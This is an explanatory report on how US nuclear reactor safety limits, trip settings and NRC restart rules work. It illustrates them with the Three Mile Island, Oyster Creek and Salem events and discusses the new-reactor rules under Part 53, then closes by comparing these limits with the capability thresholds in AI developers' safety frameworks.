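The assumptions about uneven power were the hardest to check. Westinghouse had derived the ΔI penalty from a set of standard power shapes, the worst from an older study. By the 1970s its plants ran under different procedures, so it retested the shapes with a computer model that combined the core with the rest of the plant. Westinghouse simulated five kinds of disturbance, including runaway control rods, dilution of the boron that absorbs neutrons in the coolant, and sudden increases in steam flow. It started each simulation with the power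 2 percent too high, the temperature 6.5°F too high and the pressure 30 psi too low, and ignored both ΔT trips so that the DNBR would fall as far as possible.

The NRC reviewed the comparison and agreed that the penalties were cautious. Westinghouse considered the method applicable to all its plants with these trips. The NRC staff accepted that the basic approach would remain valid with new fuel and new procedures, but required the standard shapes to be checked again whenever a change could affect how power is distributed in the core.

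Their caution had a precedent. In the early 1970s, operators discovered that fuel pellets could shrink during use, an effect called densification. This raised the power at some points along the rods above what Westinghouse had calculated for a given total power. Westinghouse made the penalties stricter, and in some cases had to lower the 118 percent limit or restrict the use of certain control rods. The instruments had been working correctly, but the relation between what they measured and the state of the fuel had changed.

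### Keeping a reserve in boiling-water reactors

In boiling-water reactors, the plant's computer calculates the critical power ratio, the counterpart to DNBR, during normal operation, but no trip follows it from moment to moment. Operators must keep the ratio above the operating limit, which leaves room for the worst analysed disturbance.

To set this limit, analysts simulate each disturbance they expect during the plant's lifetime, assume the ordinary trips act at their analytical limits, and record how far the ratio falls. They add the largest fall to the safety limit. In the earlier example, the sum was 1.27, so a fuel assembly that would reach boiling transition at 7.62 megawatts could produce at most 6.0 megawatts.

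Some of the largest falls come from rising pressure. If the turbine's valves close suddenly, the pressure squeezes the steam bubbles in the core, liquid water takes their place, and power jumps. Heat passes from the centre of the fuel to the water with a time constant of 6 to 7 seconds, according to NRC's *General Electric Systems Technology Manual* (2011), so a brief spike in neutrons has little effect on the cladding. Control rods that enter quickly keep most of the extra heat from reaching the cladding.

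The size of the fall therefore depends on how fast the rods move, so a plant with slower rods needs a higher operating limit. The limit also varies with power and flow. At low flow, for instance, a pump fault could speed up the water, sweep steam out of the core and raise the power, so operators need more reserve.

This method relies on a correlation, as the Westinghouse trip does. General Electric developed its formula for critical power at a test facility in San Jose, California, using electrically heated assemblies with the same dimensions as real ones. The company defined the start of boiling transition as the point when a rod's surface temperature swung by 25°F as water repeatedly left and rewetted the surface. The formula is not assured to hold outside the tested range, which led to the long dispute over the low-pressure safety limit.

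A reserve needs no calculation during an accident, so no circuit can make an error in one. But the plant constantly gives up some power or flexibility to prepare for a disturbance that may never happen, and the reserve is only large enough for the worst case the analysts considered. A moving setpoint responds to the conditions that occur, even if nobody foresaw their cause, but only if the sensors and circuits are fast enough. Westinghouse plants use both, because their limits on starting pressure and temperature are also reserves.

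### Why several variables trip the same reactor

Different accidents show up first in different variables. If control rods withdraw quickly, the neutron flux jumps before the coolant has warmed, and the high-flux trip acts. If they withdraw slowly, the flux may stay below its trip setting while the core makes more heat than the steam generators remove, so the coolant temperature climbs until the overtemperature trip acts. If the coolant pumps stop, the cladding can overheat before warmer water reaches the thermometers, so the plant trips on low flow or on the falling frequency of the pumps' electricity supply. A leak lowers the pressure, which lowers the overtemperature setpoint and may also set off the separate low-pressure trip.

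Using different variables for the same purpose is called diversity. Redundant channels for one variable help little if engineers have made the same mistake in all of them, as happened at Duke Power Company's McGuire station in North Carolina and Catawba station in South Carolina.

In July 1991 engineers at McGuire were adjusting the overtemperature trip for a new load of fuel when they noticed that an amplifier in the temperature term had too much gain. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-52* (1991), the amplifier reached its maximum output of 10 volts at an average coolant temperature of about 597°F at McGuire and 592°F at Catawba, although the circuit was supposed to work up to 630°F. Above those temperatures, further heating no longer lowered the setpoint.

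The error arose when McGuire switched to a new type of fuel. Its engineers raised K₂ from 0.0133 to 0.0222 per °F to suit the fuel, but did not rearrange the circuit to make room for the larger signal. Catawba's K₂ had been raised to 0.02401, so with its coolant at 602°F, 10 degrees past the point where the circuit saturated, the setpoint would have been 24 points too high. If Catawba's normal temperature was close to Seabrook's, the correction stopped working only a few degrees above normal. The fault had been there since 1983 at McGuire and since the first startup at Catawba.

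Duke Power replaced resistors in the circuits within two days of reporting the problem. On 31 July Commonwealth Edison, a utility in Illinois, reported similar conditions at its Braidwood and Byron stations. An error of this kind can affect several plants, because they may scale the same equipment by the same method.

Having diverse trips limited the effect of the error, because the high-flux and high-pressure trips do not depend on the faulty amplifier. The NRC wrote that the overtemperature trip was only a backup for several kinds of disturbance, so in those cases the plants would have lost the backup but kept the primary trip. The NRC's main concern was certain rod withdrawals, for which the overtemperature trip could be the primary one. The other trips might still have stopped the reactor, but they were not designed to follow DNBR, and the notice does not estimate how low the ratio could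 have gone.

Trips can also be less diverse than their number suggests. The overtemperature and overpower trips have different equations, but both take ΔT and average temperature from the same sensors. A fault in those sensors would affect both, while the high-flux trip, which uses the neutron detectors, would still work.

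## What happens when a limit is crossed

A plant can fail to meet its limits in several ways, and the Code of Federal Regulations sets a different duty for each. Pressure can pass a safety limit, technicians can find a trip channel that would not have worked, or a pump that the licence requires can break down.

| What has happened | What the licensee must do | Who decides on restart |
|---|---|---|
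| The plant has exceeded a safety limit | Shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, find the cause and record how it will prevent a repeat | The NRC |
| An automatic safety system does not function as required | Take appropriate action, which may include shutdown, then notify, review and record | The licensee |
| The plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation | Shut down, or follow a remedy in the technical specifications, until it meets the condition | The licensee |
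| A variable has passed an analytical limit | Nothing, unless the event also belongs in another row | Nobody |

A plant that shuts down over a broken pump can restart once the pump is repaired, but a plant that exceeds its safety limit on pressure, even by a few psi for a second, needs the regulator's approval to restart. The difference is probably deliberate, because by the time a variable passes a safety limit, either the protection has failed or the accident analysis was wrong, and the company's own judgement of its plant is in doubt.

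### Deadlines

The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants set time limits for shutting down, which the section on technical specifications does not. An operator who exceeds a core or pressure limit at power has one hour to bring the reactor to hot standby, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot. If the pressure limit is exceeded when the reactor is already shut down, the operator has five minutes to bring the pressure back within the limit. The NRC staff do not ask for a cooldown in that case, because uneven cooling would add stress to steel that the pressure is already straining.

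Under 10 CFR 50.72, licensees have long had four hours to telephone the NRC after starting a shutdown that their specifications require, or after an unplanned trip of a running reactor. They have eight hours if they find that the plant was in an unanalysed condition that significantly degraded safety, which is the closest the rules come to a duty to report a missed analytical limit. 10 CFR 50.73 also requires a written report within 60 days.

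Limiting conditions for operation leave more time. Some remedies give the operator a fixed period to repair the equipment, and others allow the plant to run indefinitely with a substitute measure. A licensee who completes the remedy in time complies with the licence, even though the plant ran for a while with less equipment than the condition requires. Licensees may also start the repair period on purpose, for instance to maintain a pump, but the staff warn them not to do so for convenience.

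If no remedy fits the situation, the operator has one hour to prepare for shutdown and coordinate the loss of electricity with the grid dispatcher. The reactor must be in hot standby within 7 hours, cooler within 13 and in cold shutdown within 37. If it reaches hot standby after two hours, the later deadlines do not change, so the operator does not lose repair time by shutting down faster. The slow schedule limits thermal stress and lowers the chance of a new upset while safety equipment is out of service.

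### When shutting down would make matters worse

A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, without exception. The same section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires plants that reprocess spent fuel and exceed one to take the corrective action in their specifications or shut down the affected part of the process, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety". *Technical safety requirements* (10 CFR 76.87), which governs the enrichment plants of the United States Enrichment Corporation, excuses a shutdown that would increase the risk to the public or to plant workers.

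This is probably because these plants are chemical factories, where stopping is not always safe. A tank of hot radioactive liquid may need constant stirring and cooling. In older enrichment plants, uranium hexafluoride stays a gas only while it is warm, and it can solidify in the pipes if the process stops. Shutting down a reactor, by contrast, removes by far the largest source of heat.

Neither exception specifies who judges that a shutdown would be worse, or how sure that person must be. In practice the operator on duty has to decide. Afterwards, a reprocessing plant that has shut down needs the Commission's permission to resume, whereas the enrichment rule requires only a review, a record and in some cases a notification.

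Reactor rules have narrower exceptions elsewhere. If the water in a spent fuel pool is below the required level while the plant is moving fuel there, the standard remedy is to stop moving fuel, because shutting down the reactor would not help the pool. A general clause, 10 CFR 50.54(x), also lets licensees depart from their specifications in an emergency when they must act immediately to protect public safety and can see no equally protective action that complies.

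### Heat after a trip

Decay heat is the reason a tripped reactor still needs cooling. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, two physicists, derived a simple approximation for it in the 1940s:

share of full power = 0.0622 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here t is the time since the trip and T is how long the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. One hour after a trip that follows a year of operation, the formula gives 0.0622 × (0.194 − 0.032), or about 1 percent. The results for the 3,400-megawatt core used in the earlier examples are as follows.

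| Time after the trip | Share of full power | Heat | Boiling water it could turn to steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 205 MW | 330 tonnes per hour |
| 1 minute | 2.5% | 87 MW | 140 tonnes per hour |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 34 MW | 55 tonnes per hour |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 15 MW | 24 tonnes per hour |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 4 MW | 7 tonnes per hour |

Modern standards give somewhat higher values for decay heat in the first hours after a trip. The heat falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so if a plant loses cooling an hour after a trip, the remaining heat can still boil away the water around the core.

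The standard core safety limits for Westinghouse plants apply only while the reactor is critical or starting up, because a shut-down reactor produces little power. After the control rods are inserted, core cooling depends mainly on the operators and on limiting conditions for operation, which require pumps and water supplies to be available.

### Three Mile Island, March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a Babcock & Wilcox pressurised-water reactor, was running at 97 percent power when its feedwater pumps stopped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident said it began at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979.

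| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | A relief valve on the pressuriser opens at 2,255 psig |
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips on high pressure at 2,355 psig |
| 13 seconds | Pressure has fallen to 2,205 psig and the valve should close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency cooling pumps start automatically as pressure nears 1,600 psig |
| 4 to 5 minutes | Operators stop one of these pumps and cut back the other |
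| 73 and 100 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps, which are vibrating because of steam in the water |
| 142 minutes | Operators close a second valve behind the stuck one, which stops the leak |

The operators cut back the emergency cooling because the water level in the pressuriser was high and rising, and they had been trained to avoid filling it completely. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressuriser, while the system as a whole was losing water through the open valve. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

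When the last coolant pumps stopped, the core was still producing more than 20 megawatts of heat, a little under 1 percent of full power. The water level soon fell below the top of the fuel, and about half of the core eventually melted.

The high-pressure trip had worked at its setting, and pressure stayed well below its safety limit. A trip setting guarantees only that the chain reaction stops in time. Afterwards, the amount of water in the core mattered most, and no instrument measured it.

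Within days of the accident, the NRC warned other operators in a bulletin, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1 April 1979), that several aspects of it might apply to their plants. The agency then had the owners of Babcock & Wilcox reactors reverse the order of two pressure settings. Before the accident, the relief valve opened at 2,255 psig and the reactor tripped at 2,355, so a plant could often get through a disturbance without tripping. Afterwards, the reactor tripped at 2,300 psig and the valve opened at 2,450. This caused more trips, but the valve opened far less often. In 1980 the NRC added requirements for plants generally, including instruments that show directly whether relief valves are open.

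The NRC also kept the undamaged Unit 1 shut down, although that reactor had exceeded no limit. According to *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, the agency set up a board in August 1979 to hold hearings on whether Unit 1 could run safely. The reactor restarted only in 1985. The NRC's power over restarts is therefore wider than the rule on safety limits suggests.

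### Oyster Creek, May 1979

Oyster Creek in New Jersey was an early boiling-water reactor, with a core inside a steel cylinder called the shroud. Water outside the shroud could reach the core only through five external loops of pipe. On 2 May the plant was at 98 percent power with one loop out of use. A transformer that brought in power from the grid had also been out of service for about two hours, and the licence allowed seven days.

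A technician's routine test caused a false high-pressure signal at 1:51 p.m., and the reactor tripped. The turbine tripped 13 seconds later, and two of the three feedwater pumps lost power because of the missing transformer. The third stopped because it could not draw enough water. An operator closed the main steam valves after 43 seconds to save water, and then started an isolation condenser, which removes decay heat by condensing steam from the vessel.

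The condenser returned the water to the space outside the shroud. At about that time, the operators closed the main valves in the loops that were still open. They closed two loops under a standing order that the plant should have withdrawn after changing its equipment, and probably closed the others to prepare for restarting the pumps. Only 2-inch bypass lines now connected the space outside the shroud to the core, so water boiled away in the core faster than it could flow back.

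| Height above the fuel | What the level meant |
|---|---|
| 13 ft 4 in | Level before the event |
| 11 ft 5 in | Low level, which trips the reactor |
| 7 ft 2 in | Low-low level, which starts emergency cooling |
| 4 ft 8 in | Triple-low level, which sounds an alarm |
| 1 to 3.5 ft | Lowest level inside the shroud, by various calculations |

The gauges for the first two settings measured the water level outside the shroud. According to the NRC's *Indication of Low Water Level in the Oyster Creek Reactor* (1979), the level there never fell below 9 ft 8 in, so the emergency cooling did not start. The NRC's *Oyster Creek Log Summary*, a training text, gives a reading of about 14.4 feet at one point. The triple-low instruments inside the shroud gave the alarm 172 seconds after the trip.

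The NRC's *Oyster Creek Transient Resulting in Low Core Water Level* (1979) reports that the operators sent staff to check the instruments after ten minutes. They found that the signal was real, but the valves stayed closed. About 32 minutes after the trip, the operators started a pump, saw the water level outside the core drop three feet in under two minutes, and stopped the pump. They started another at 39 minutes, and the levels evened out at 11 ft 4 in. The water in the core had been below the triple-low level for roughly half an hour.

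The NRC confirmed that the fuel had stayed covered, and found no damage. Neither the coolant samples nor the monitors on the plant's stack showed an unusual rise in radioactivity.

It was less clear whether the plant had violated a safety limit. Its licence made 4 ft 8 in a safety limit only when the reactor was in the shutdown condition, and the operators had not moved the mode switch to that position. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1979) records that the agency and the company treated the event as a violation anyway. No fuel was damaged. The plant went to cold shutdown, and on 30 May the NRC authorised it to restart under 10 CFR 50.36(c)(1), the paragraph on safety limits.

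The limit had been set 4 ft 8 in above the top of the fuel because that was the lowest level the plant's instruments could monitor. During the event, the water fell below the limit by between a quarter and four-fifths of that distance, depending on the calculation. The remaining margin protected the fuel when other instruments misled the operators.

The company told the NRC about the event an hour and a half after it began, although its procedure allowed only one hour. The plant had changed that procedure in response to the NRC's *Events Relevant to Boiling Water Power Reactors* (1979), a bulletin about Three Mile Island issued 18 days before the event. In the NRC's *Status of May 2 Event at Oyster Creek* (1979), a transcript of a briefing for the Commissioners, the staff said the company called because it was concerned that it might have exceeded the safety limit.

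Before the restart, the NRC extended the water-level limit to all modes of operation and added a second safety limit, which requires at least two loops to stay open unless the vessel's head is off and the vessel is flooded. The second limit is unusual because it covers the position of valves rather than a process variable. The staff's reason was that the gauges show the level in the core only if water can flow freely between the two sides. The company also agreed to propose a limiting safety system setting that would start the isolation condensers automatically on low-low water level.

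The new limit led to a second violation on 11 September 1987. An operator isolating a leak closed one of the two open loops, leaving fewer than two in service for about two and a half minutes. The reactor was already shut down, with its water at about 140°F, so there was little danger to the fuel. According to the NRC training text, an investigation found that parts of the alarm printout that recorded the closed valves had gone into a toilet. Two supervisors and three operators were suspended during the investigation. The text gives no motive, but staff have a reason to hide even a harmless violation when only the regulator can allow a restart.

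### Salem, February 1983

The Westinghouse reactors at the Salem plant in New Jersey each have two trip breakers in series, and opening either one drops the control rods. On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up at 20 percent power when low water in a steam generator set off a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators who saw the water level falling tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, without knowing that the automatic trip had failed.

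The plant restarted. On 25 February, at 12 percent power, the same kind of signal arrived and both breakers failed again. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to the plant's *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983). Plant staff discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when NRC inspectors' questions led them to recheck the computer's record of events.

The signal had reached the breakers each time, so the fault came after the sensors, the setpoint and the logic. An automatic trip worked by cutting power to a small device on each breaker, which then released a lever to push the breaker open. The push took at most 31 ounces of force. Pressing the manual button also energised a second coil, which opened the breaker in a different way.

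In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, which Dircks (1983) sent to the Commissioners, the staff attributed the breaker failures mainly to wear, made worse by poor maintenance and too little lubricant. The plant had no maintenance procedure for these breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since their installation. Its work orders for repairs in January 1983 classed them as unrelated to safety. A breaker on Unit 2 had failed in August 1982 and another in January 1983, and the NRC had issued warnings about similar devices since 1977.

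The plant had different trip variables and redundant channels, but they all depended on two breakers of the same design, maintained in the same way. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, puts the normal chance that one train of the trip system fails at 0.15 percent, and the chance that the second then fails too at 19 percent. Both therefore fail about once in 3,500 demands, compared with about once in 440,000 if the failures were independent.

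With both breakers failed, the analysis puts the chance of core damage in each event at 0.23 percent. It assumes a 10 percent chance that the operators would not trip the reactor by hand, and about a 2.3 percent chance that the other safeguards would then fail. These numbers may be too high for Salem, because the model did not account for the reactor's low power. The staff also calculated that, even without a reactor trip, pressure would stay within design limits in the worst case if someone tripped the turbine within about a minute and a half of losing feedwater. They judged that operators could do this in less than half a minute, although one operator had questioned why the procedure required him to trip the turbine.

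The regulation's wording required "appropriate action" on the failed breakers and left the decision to restart to the company. In practice, the NRC set conditions that the company had to meet first. They included new devices on the breakers, which the manufacturer tested 25 times each and the plant another ten times. The plant also had to test the breakers within 24 hours before each startup.

Nobody noticed the failure on 22 February, so the required review did not take place. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* describes the requirements that Generic Letter 83-28 then set for other plants on 8 July 1983. An ATWS, or anticipated transient without scram, is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. Licensees had to describe how they would analyse every unscheduled shutdown before restarting, and whether they could record the data needed to do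 so. Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants had to send the automatic signal to the second coil as well as the first.

The NRC's 1984 rule on such events, 10 CFR 50.62, requires pressurised-water reactors to have equipment, separate from the trip system and of a different kind, that trips the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps. If the rods fail to drop, the equipment limits the rise in pressure and keeps the steam generators supplied with water.

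## Reactors without metal-clad fuel

Every reactor in these events had its fuel in zirconium tubes. Some newer designs instead hold their uranium in billions of coated grains or dissolve it in the liquid coolant. The Part 50 definition of a safety limit can still apply to these designs, but engineers can no longer identify a power or temperature at which the barrier starts to fail.

### Fuel that fails one particle at a time

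TRISO (tri-structural isotropic) fuel is made of coated particles a little under a millimetre across. Each has a kernel of uranium compound inside a layer of porous carbon, which leaves room for gas. Around that are a layer of dense carbon, a shell of silicon carbide, which holds in most fission products, and another layer of dense carbon. Manufacturers press thousands of particles with graphite into pebbles or short cylinders, and most designs cool the fuel with helium. One example is Kaleidos, a 1-megawatt reactor from the American company Radiant. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026), Radiant has applied for a licence to receive TRISO fuel at a site in Tennessee.

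Each particle is a tiny pressure vessel. Gas builds up inside it, some fission products corrode the silicon carbide, and heat speeds up the damage. The particles differ slightly in thickness and flaws, so they fail at different times. Designers commonly keep the fuel below about 1,600°C in accidents, although silicon carbide breaks down quickly only near 2,000°C. The 1,600°C limit is a convention supported by tests, and nothing changes abruptly at that temperature.

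In one test, Idaho National Laboratory irradiated about 300,000 particles and detected no failures. When none of n particles fails, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which here is 1 in 100,000. A core with 5 billion particles could therefore contain 50,000 failed particles and still be consistent with the test result.

The 50,000 failed particles would hold only a hundred-thousandth of the core's fuel, the same share as half a rod in a large pressurised-water reactor, which has about 50,000 rods. A rule against any failure would be impossible to meet and would add little safety. The older critical power limit for boiling-water reactors already accepts a small fraction of rods in boiling transition, and particle fuel takes the same idea much further. The failure estimate applies only to particles made like the tested ones, and the particles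 in a badly made batch could fail together.

### Limiting the release

The NRC's 2024 proposed licensing rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, compares two ways of limiting damage. Traditional fuel design limits protect one barrier against a known way of failing, such as a boiling crisis at the cladding. The alternative, a "specified acceptable system radionuclide release design limit" (SARRDL), caps how far the amount of radioactive material circulating in the plant may rise during normal operation or an expected disturbance.

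In a helium-cooled reactor, operators can measure this amount by sampling the gas. When release and removal balance:

circulating amount = release rate ÷ (clean-up rate + decay rate)

Suppose a clean-up system filters 10 percent of the helium each hour. Xenon-133, a fission gas with a half-life of about five days, decays at about 0.55 percent an hour. If the clean-up system stopped, the removal rate would fall from 10.55 to 0.55 percent an hour, and over several weeks the xenon in the helium would rise to about 19 times its former level without another particle failing. The reading is therefore a good measure of what would escape if a pipe broke and the helium blew out, but a poor guide to the number of broken particles unless operators also know how well the clean-up system is working.

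A limit on release is reached only after some of the barrier has failed. Waiting until then is reasonable if failures come slowly and each one is small, and if the dose would be acceptable even if all the material allowed to circulate escaped. Measuring the circulating material misses caesium, which can collect in the graphite and come out only when an accident heats it, and particles that can weaken for months before they leak. Designers therefore need a separate analysis of how much an accident would release.

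The release limit is part of an approach the NRC calls functional containment. In a 2018 paper, its staff described this as a barrier, or several barriers taken together, that effectively limits the movement of radioactive material to the environment. In a helium-cooled reactor, the barriers would include the fuel kernels, their coatings, the graphite, the helium pressure boundary and the building. No single barrier has to hold all the radioactive material, so the building may not need to be airtight and pressure-resistant like the one around a water-cooled reactor.

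Tom Gurdziel, a member of the public, objected that a traditional containment building had been able to withstand events such as a hydrogen burn. In its responses to comments on the rule, the NRC (2026) said that the new framework does not prohibit such buildings and ensures an equivalent level of safety. This does not fully answer him, because a strong building also gives some protection against accidents that analysts missed, while the case for doing without one depends on the analysts having understood how the fuel behaves.

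### Liquid fuel

In some molten-salt reactors, uranium is dissolved in a hot fluoride or chloride salt that also serves as the coolant. The fuel is already liquid, so a limit on fuel melting makes no sense, and there is no cladding for steam to insulate. The salt holds many fission products chemically, but xenon and krypton bubble out of it, and some metals settle on the pipes.

In a reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, the nearest equivalent of metal cladding is the vessel and piping. A safety limit of the Part 50 kind could apply to the temperature of that metal, which weakens slowly under heat and load. As with coated particles, the damage depends on time as well as temperature, so a few minutes above a limit might do less damage than months just below it. Salt of the wrong composition also corrodes the metal or makes uranium settle out.

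Liquid fuel also spreads the hazard around the plant. Gases from the salt go to tanks and filters, and in many designs operators can drain all the fuel into a separate tank after a shutdown. A limit on reactor power or temperature does not cover how much radioactive material has gathered in those places.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran an experimental molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969 and left the frozen salt in its drain tanks. Radiation slowly freed fluorine from the salt, and uranium moved through the pipes as uranium hexafluoride gas to a charcoal filter, where staff found it in 1994.

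### Technical specifications under Part 53

The new rule, 10 CFR Part 53, is an optional route for licensing any kind of commercial reactor. Developers of reactors not cooled by water previously had to seek exemptions from rules written for water-cooled ones, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC announced the new rule on 25 March 2026. A correction notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives its publication date as 30 March and its effective date as 29 April.

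Section 53.710 of the online federal code (eCFR), *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, covers technical specifications. It names neither safety limits nor limiting safety system settings. Its main provisions compare with the older section as follows.

| Subject | 10 CFR 50.36 | 10 CFR 53.710 |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Safety limits on process variables that protect barriers | Limits on radioactive inventory that could cause an excessive release in a design-basis accident |
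| Limits on operation | Settings for automatic protective devices | Operating limits that, if exceeded, could lead to the loss of a required safety function |
| Limiting conditions for operation | Required for items that meet any of four criteria | Required for all safety-related equipment |
| Tests and inspections | Surveillance requirements | Surveillance requirements |
| Duty if a main limit is exceeded | Shut down, and restart only when the NRC allows it | None stated in the section |

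A design-basis accident is one that the plant must be able to withstand, and safety-related equipment is the equipment that analysts rely on in such accidents. Under the new rule, the main measure of the outcome is the dose to people off site. The reactor regulations have long used a dose of 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) over the worst two hours at the boundary of the exclusion area.

The inventory limits cover "the reactor system and supporting systems", which suits the tanks and filters of a molten-salt plant. The NRC says designers could treat a SARRDL as one of the operating limits. When a plant does not meet a limiting condition for operation, the section still requires a shutdown or a permitted remedy. It also requires design elements and administrative controls much like the older ones, and further control measures for equipment significant to safety but not safety-related.

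A Part 53 licence could reserve the decision on restart to the NRC, but 53.710 does not require it to. This omission may matter more than the missing names. The NRC would still have other ways to keep a plant shut, as it did with the undamaged unit at Three Mile Island.

### The NRC's reasons and the objections

In the proposal, the NRC said it would not carry over safety limits or the associated settings. It said designers can now assess a plant's risks systematically and can calculate a source term, the amount and type of radioactive material an accident would release, from the physical processes involved. The agency said both abilities supported an alternative to limits based on barriers.

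The change may be small for water-cooled reactors. For designs that used the traditional fuel limits, the NRC expected the design criteria and specifications under Part 53 to "define similar requirements" to the old safety limits and settings. That makes sense, because a boiling crisis damages cladding under either rule.

Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor developer, called the section on specifications overly prescriptive and "decoupled from operational reality". It argued that requiring specifications for so many components would burden operators, and it proposed replacement text that it said mirrored 50.36. The NRC answered that only safety-related equipment would need specifications, probably fewer items than under Part 50, and that the required content was already similar. It had kept the wording similar so that plants could draw on decades of experience with the old specifications.

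The agency's answer is fair about the amount of paperwork, but it does not explain why the two best-known categories are gone. The NRC summarised the comments on this part of the rule in eight groups, and none includes a request for safety limits by name, although the company's replacement text may have restored them.

### What each kind of limit requires of the analysis

To set a limit on a variable near a barrier, engineers need tests that show when the barrier fails and an accident analysis that shows the variable stays short of that point. The analysis is fairly short because the barrier still holds the fission products, so engineers do not have to work out where they would go. The main weakness is that the limit can stop corresponding to the danger, as happened with the 785 psig limit for boiling-water reactors when it marked the edge of old test data.

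A limit can instead be derived from a safety function, which is something the plant must keep doing, such as removing heat. Suppose a small helium-cooled reactor can lose all its helium and still shed its decay heat through the graphite and the vessel wall. Analysts calculate a peak fuel temperature of 1,520°C if the accident starts at full power, and each extra percent of starting power adds 8°C. To keep the peak from exceeding 1,600°C, the operating limit could be 110 percent power. If the calculation might be 40°C too low, the limit would be 105 percent.

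No instrument needs to measure the fuel temperature, and a faster trip would hardly lower its peak, which comes many hours later and depends on decay heat. The protection comes from a margin that the plant maintains at all times, like the operating limit on critical power in boiling-water reactors. That margin is only as reliable as the model of how heat moves through the graphite, and radiation damage can change how the heat moves.

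Estimating a release takes a longer chain of analysis. Suppose that in an accident 1 part in 10,000 of some fission product leaves the particles, the graphite lets a tenth of that through, and a fifth of what gets through escapes from the plant. The total release is 1 part in 500,000. Suppose also that each factor could be three times too low. If the errors are independent, engineers can combine them as they combine instrument errors, using logarithms because the factors multiply. The combined allowance is a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, which raises the release to about 1 part in 75,000. If all three estimates are three times too low together, perhaps because the fuel was hotter than calculated, the release is 27 times higher, or about 1 part in 18,500.

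The NRC requires extra layers of protection, called defence in depth, to compensate for such uncertainty. When NEI asked how much would be enough, the agency declined to set a general amount because it depends on what is uncertain about each design. This is sensible when designs differ so much, but it leaves each applicant and its reviewers to settle the amount case by case.

Part 53 also relies on probabilistic risk assessment. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes this as a paradigm shift. But operators cannot use a calculated risk as a limit. The NRC wrote that its overall risk measures may average over a period such as a year and "would not constitute a real-time requirement". Someone still has to turn these measures into pressures, power levels or inventories that operators can check in the control room.

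All of this makes the people who review the analysis more important. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expected design approvals under Part 53 to take 18 months or less, according to Nuclear News. The NRC is also losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The rule in that article lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, which could help fill gaps in the evidence on new fuels.

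### The 2026 proposals and section 50.36

A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would amend Part 50 and other parts. Its summary of major provisions includes no change to 50.36, but the full proposal, which runs to about 550 pages, could contain a smaller amendment.

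Several of the listed changes could still affect the limits indirectly. Applicants could depart without an exemption from the General Design Criteria, which are the source of the fuel design limits underlying the core safety limits. A new section, 50.220, would let licensees propose risk-based or performance-based alternatives to existing prescriptive requirements. New definitions and draft guidance would sort events by thresholds, which could change how thoroughly a plant has to analyse some of them.

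A proposed change to 50.59 would let licensees alter some analysis methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. Accident analysts use such methods to justify analytical limits. If the change covers those methods, a plant could recalculate the margin between a trip and a safety limit without NRC review, with no change to the text of 50.36. The proposal would make the same change for plants licensed under Part 53, whose safety cases depend more on models.

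The NRC announced a further proposal in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), a trade news report, does not list 50.36 among the changes either. It does list new requirements for reporting nonemergency events, which could change the notification deadlines that now apply after a trip or a required shutdown.

Comments on the July proposal were due by 31 August, and a final rule was expected in December, according to Marlin's (2026) forum summary, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*. The September proposal allows comments for 30 days after publication in the Federal Register.

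## Thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

A company that runs a reactor needs the NRC's approval for its limits, but AI developers set their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that names the capabilities the company considers dangerous and says what it will do if its models acquire them. All three set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The idea of such frameworks came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had one.

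### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was a risk report from August, so version 3.3 probably still applied in December.

Anthropic can meet its AI R&D threshold in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" its models gaining in one year what would take two years at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, so doubling the rate of progress only by buying more computers would not meet the threshold. Anthropic must also think that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if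 it continued.

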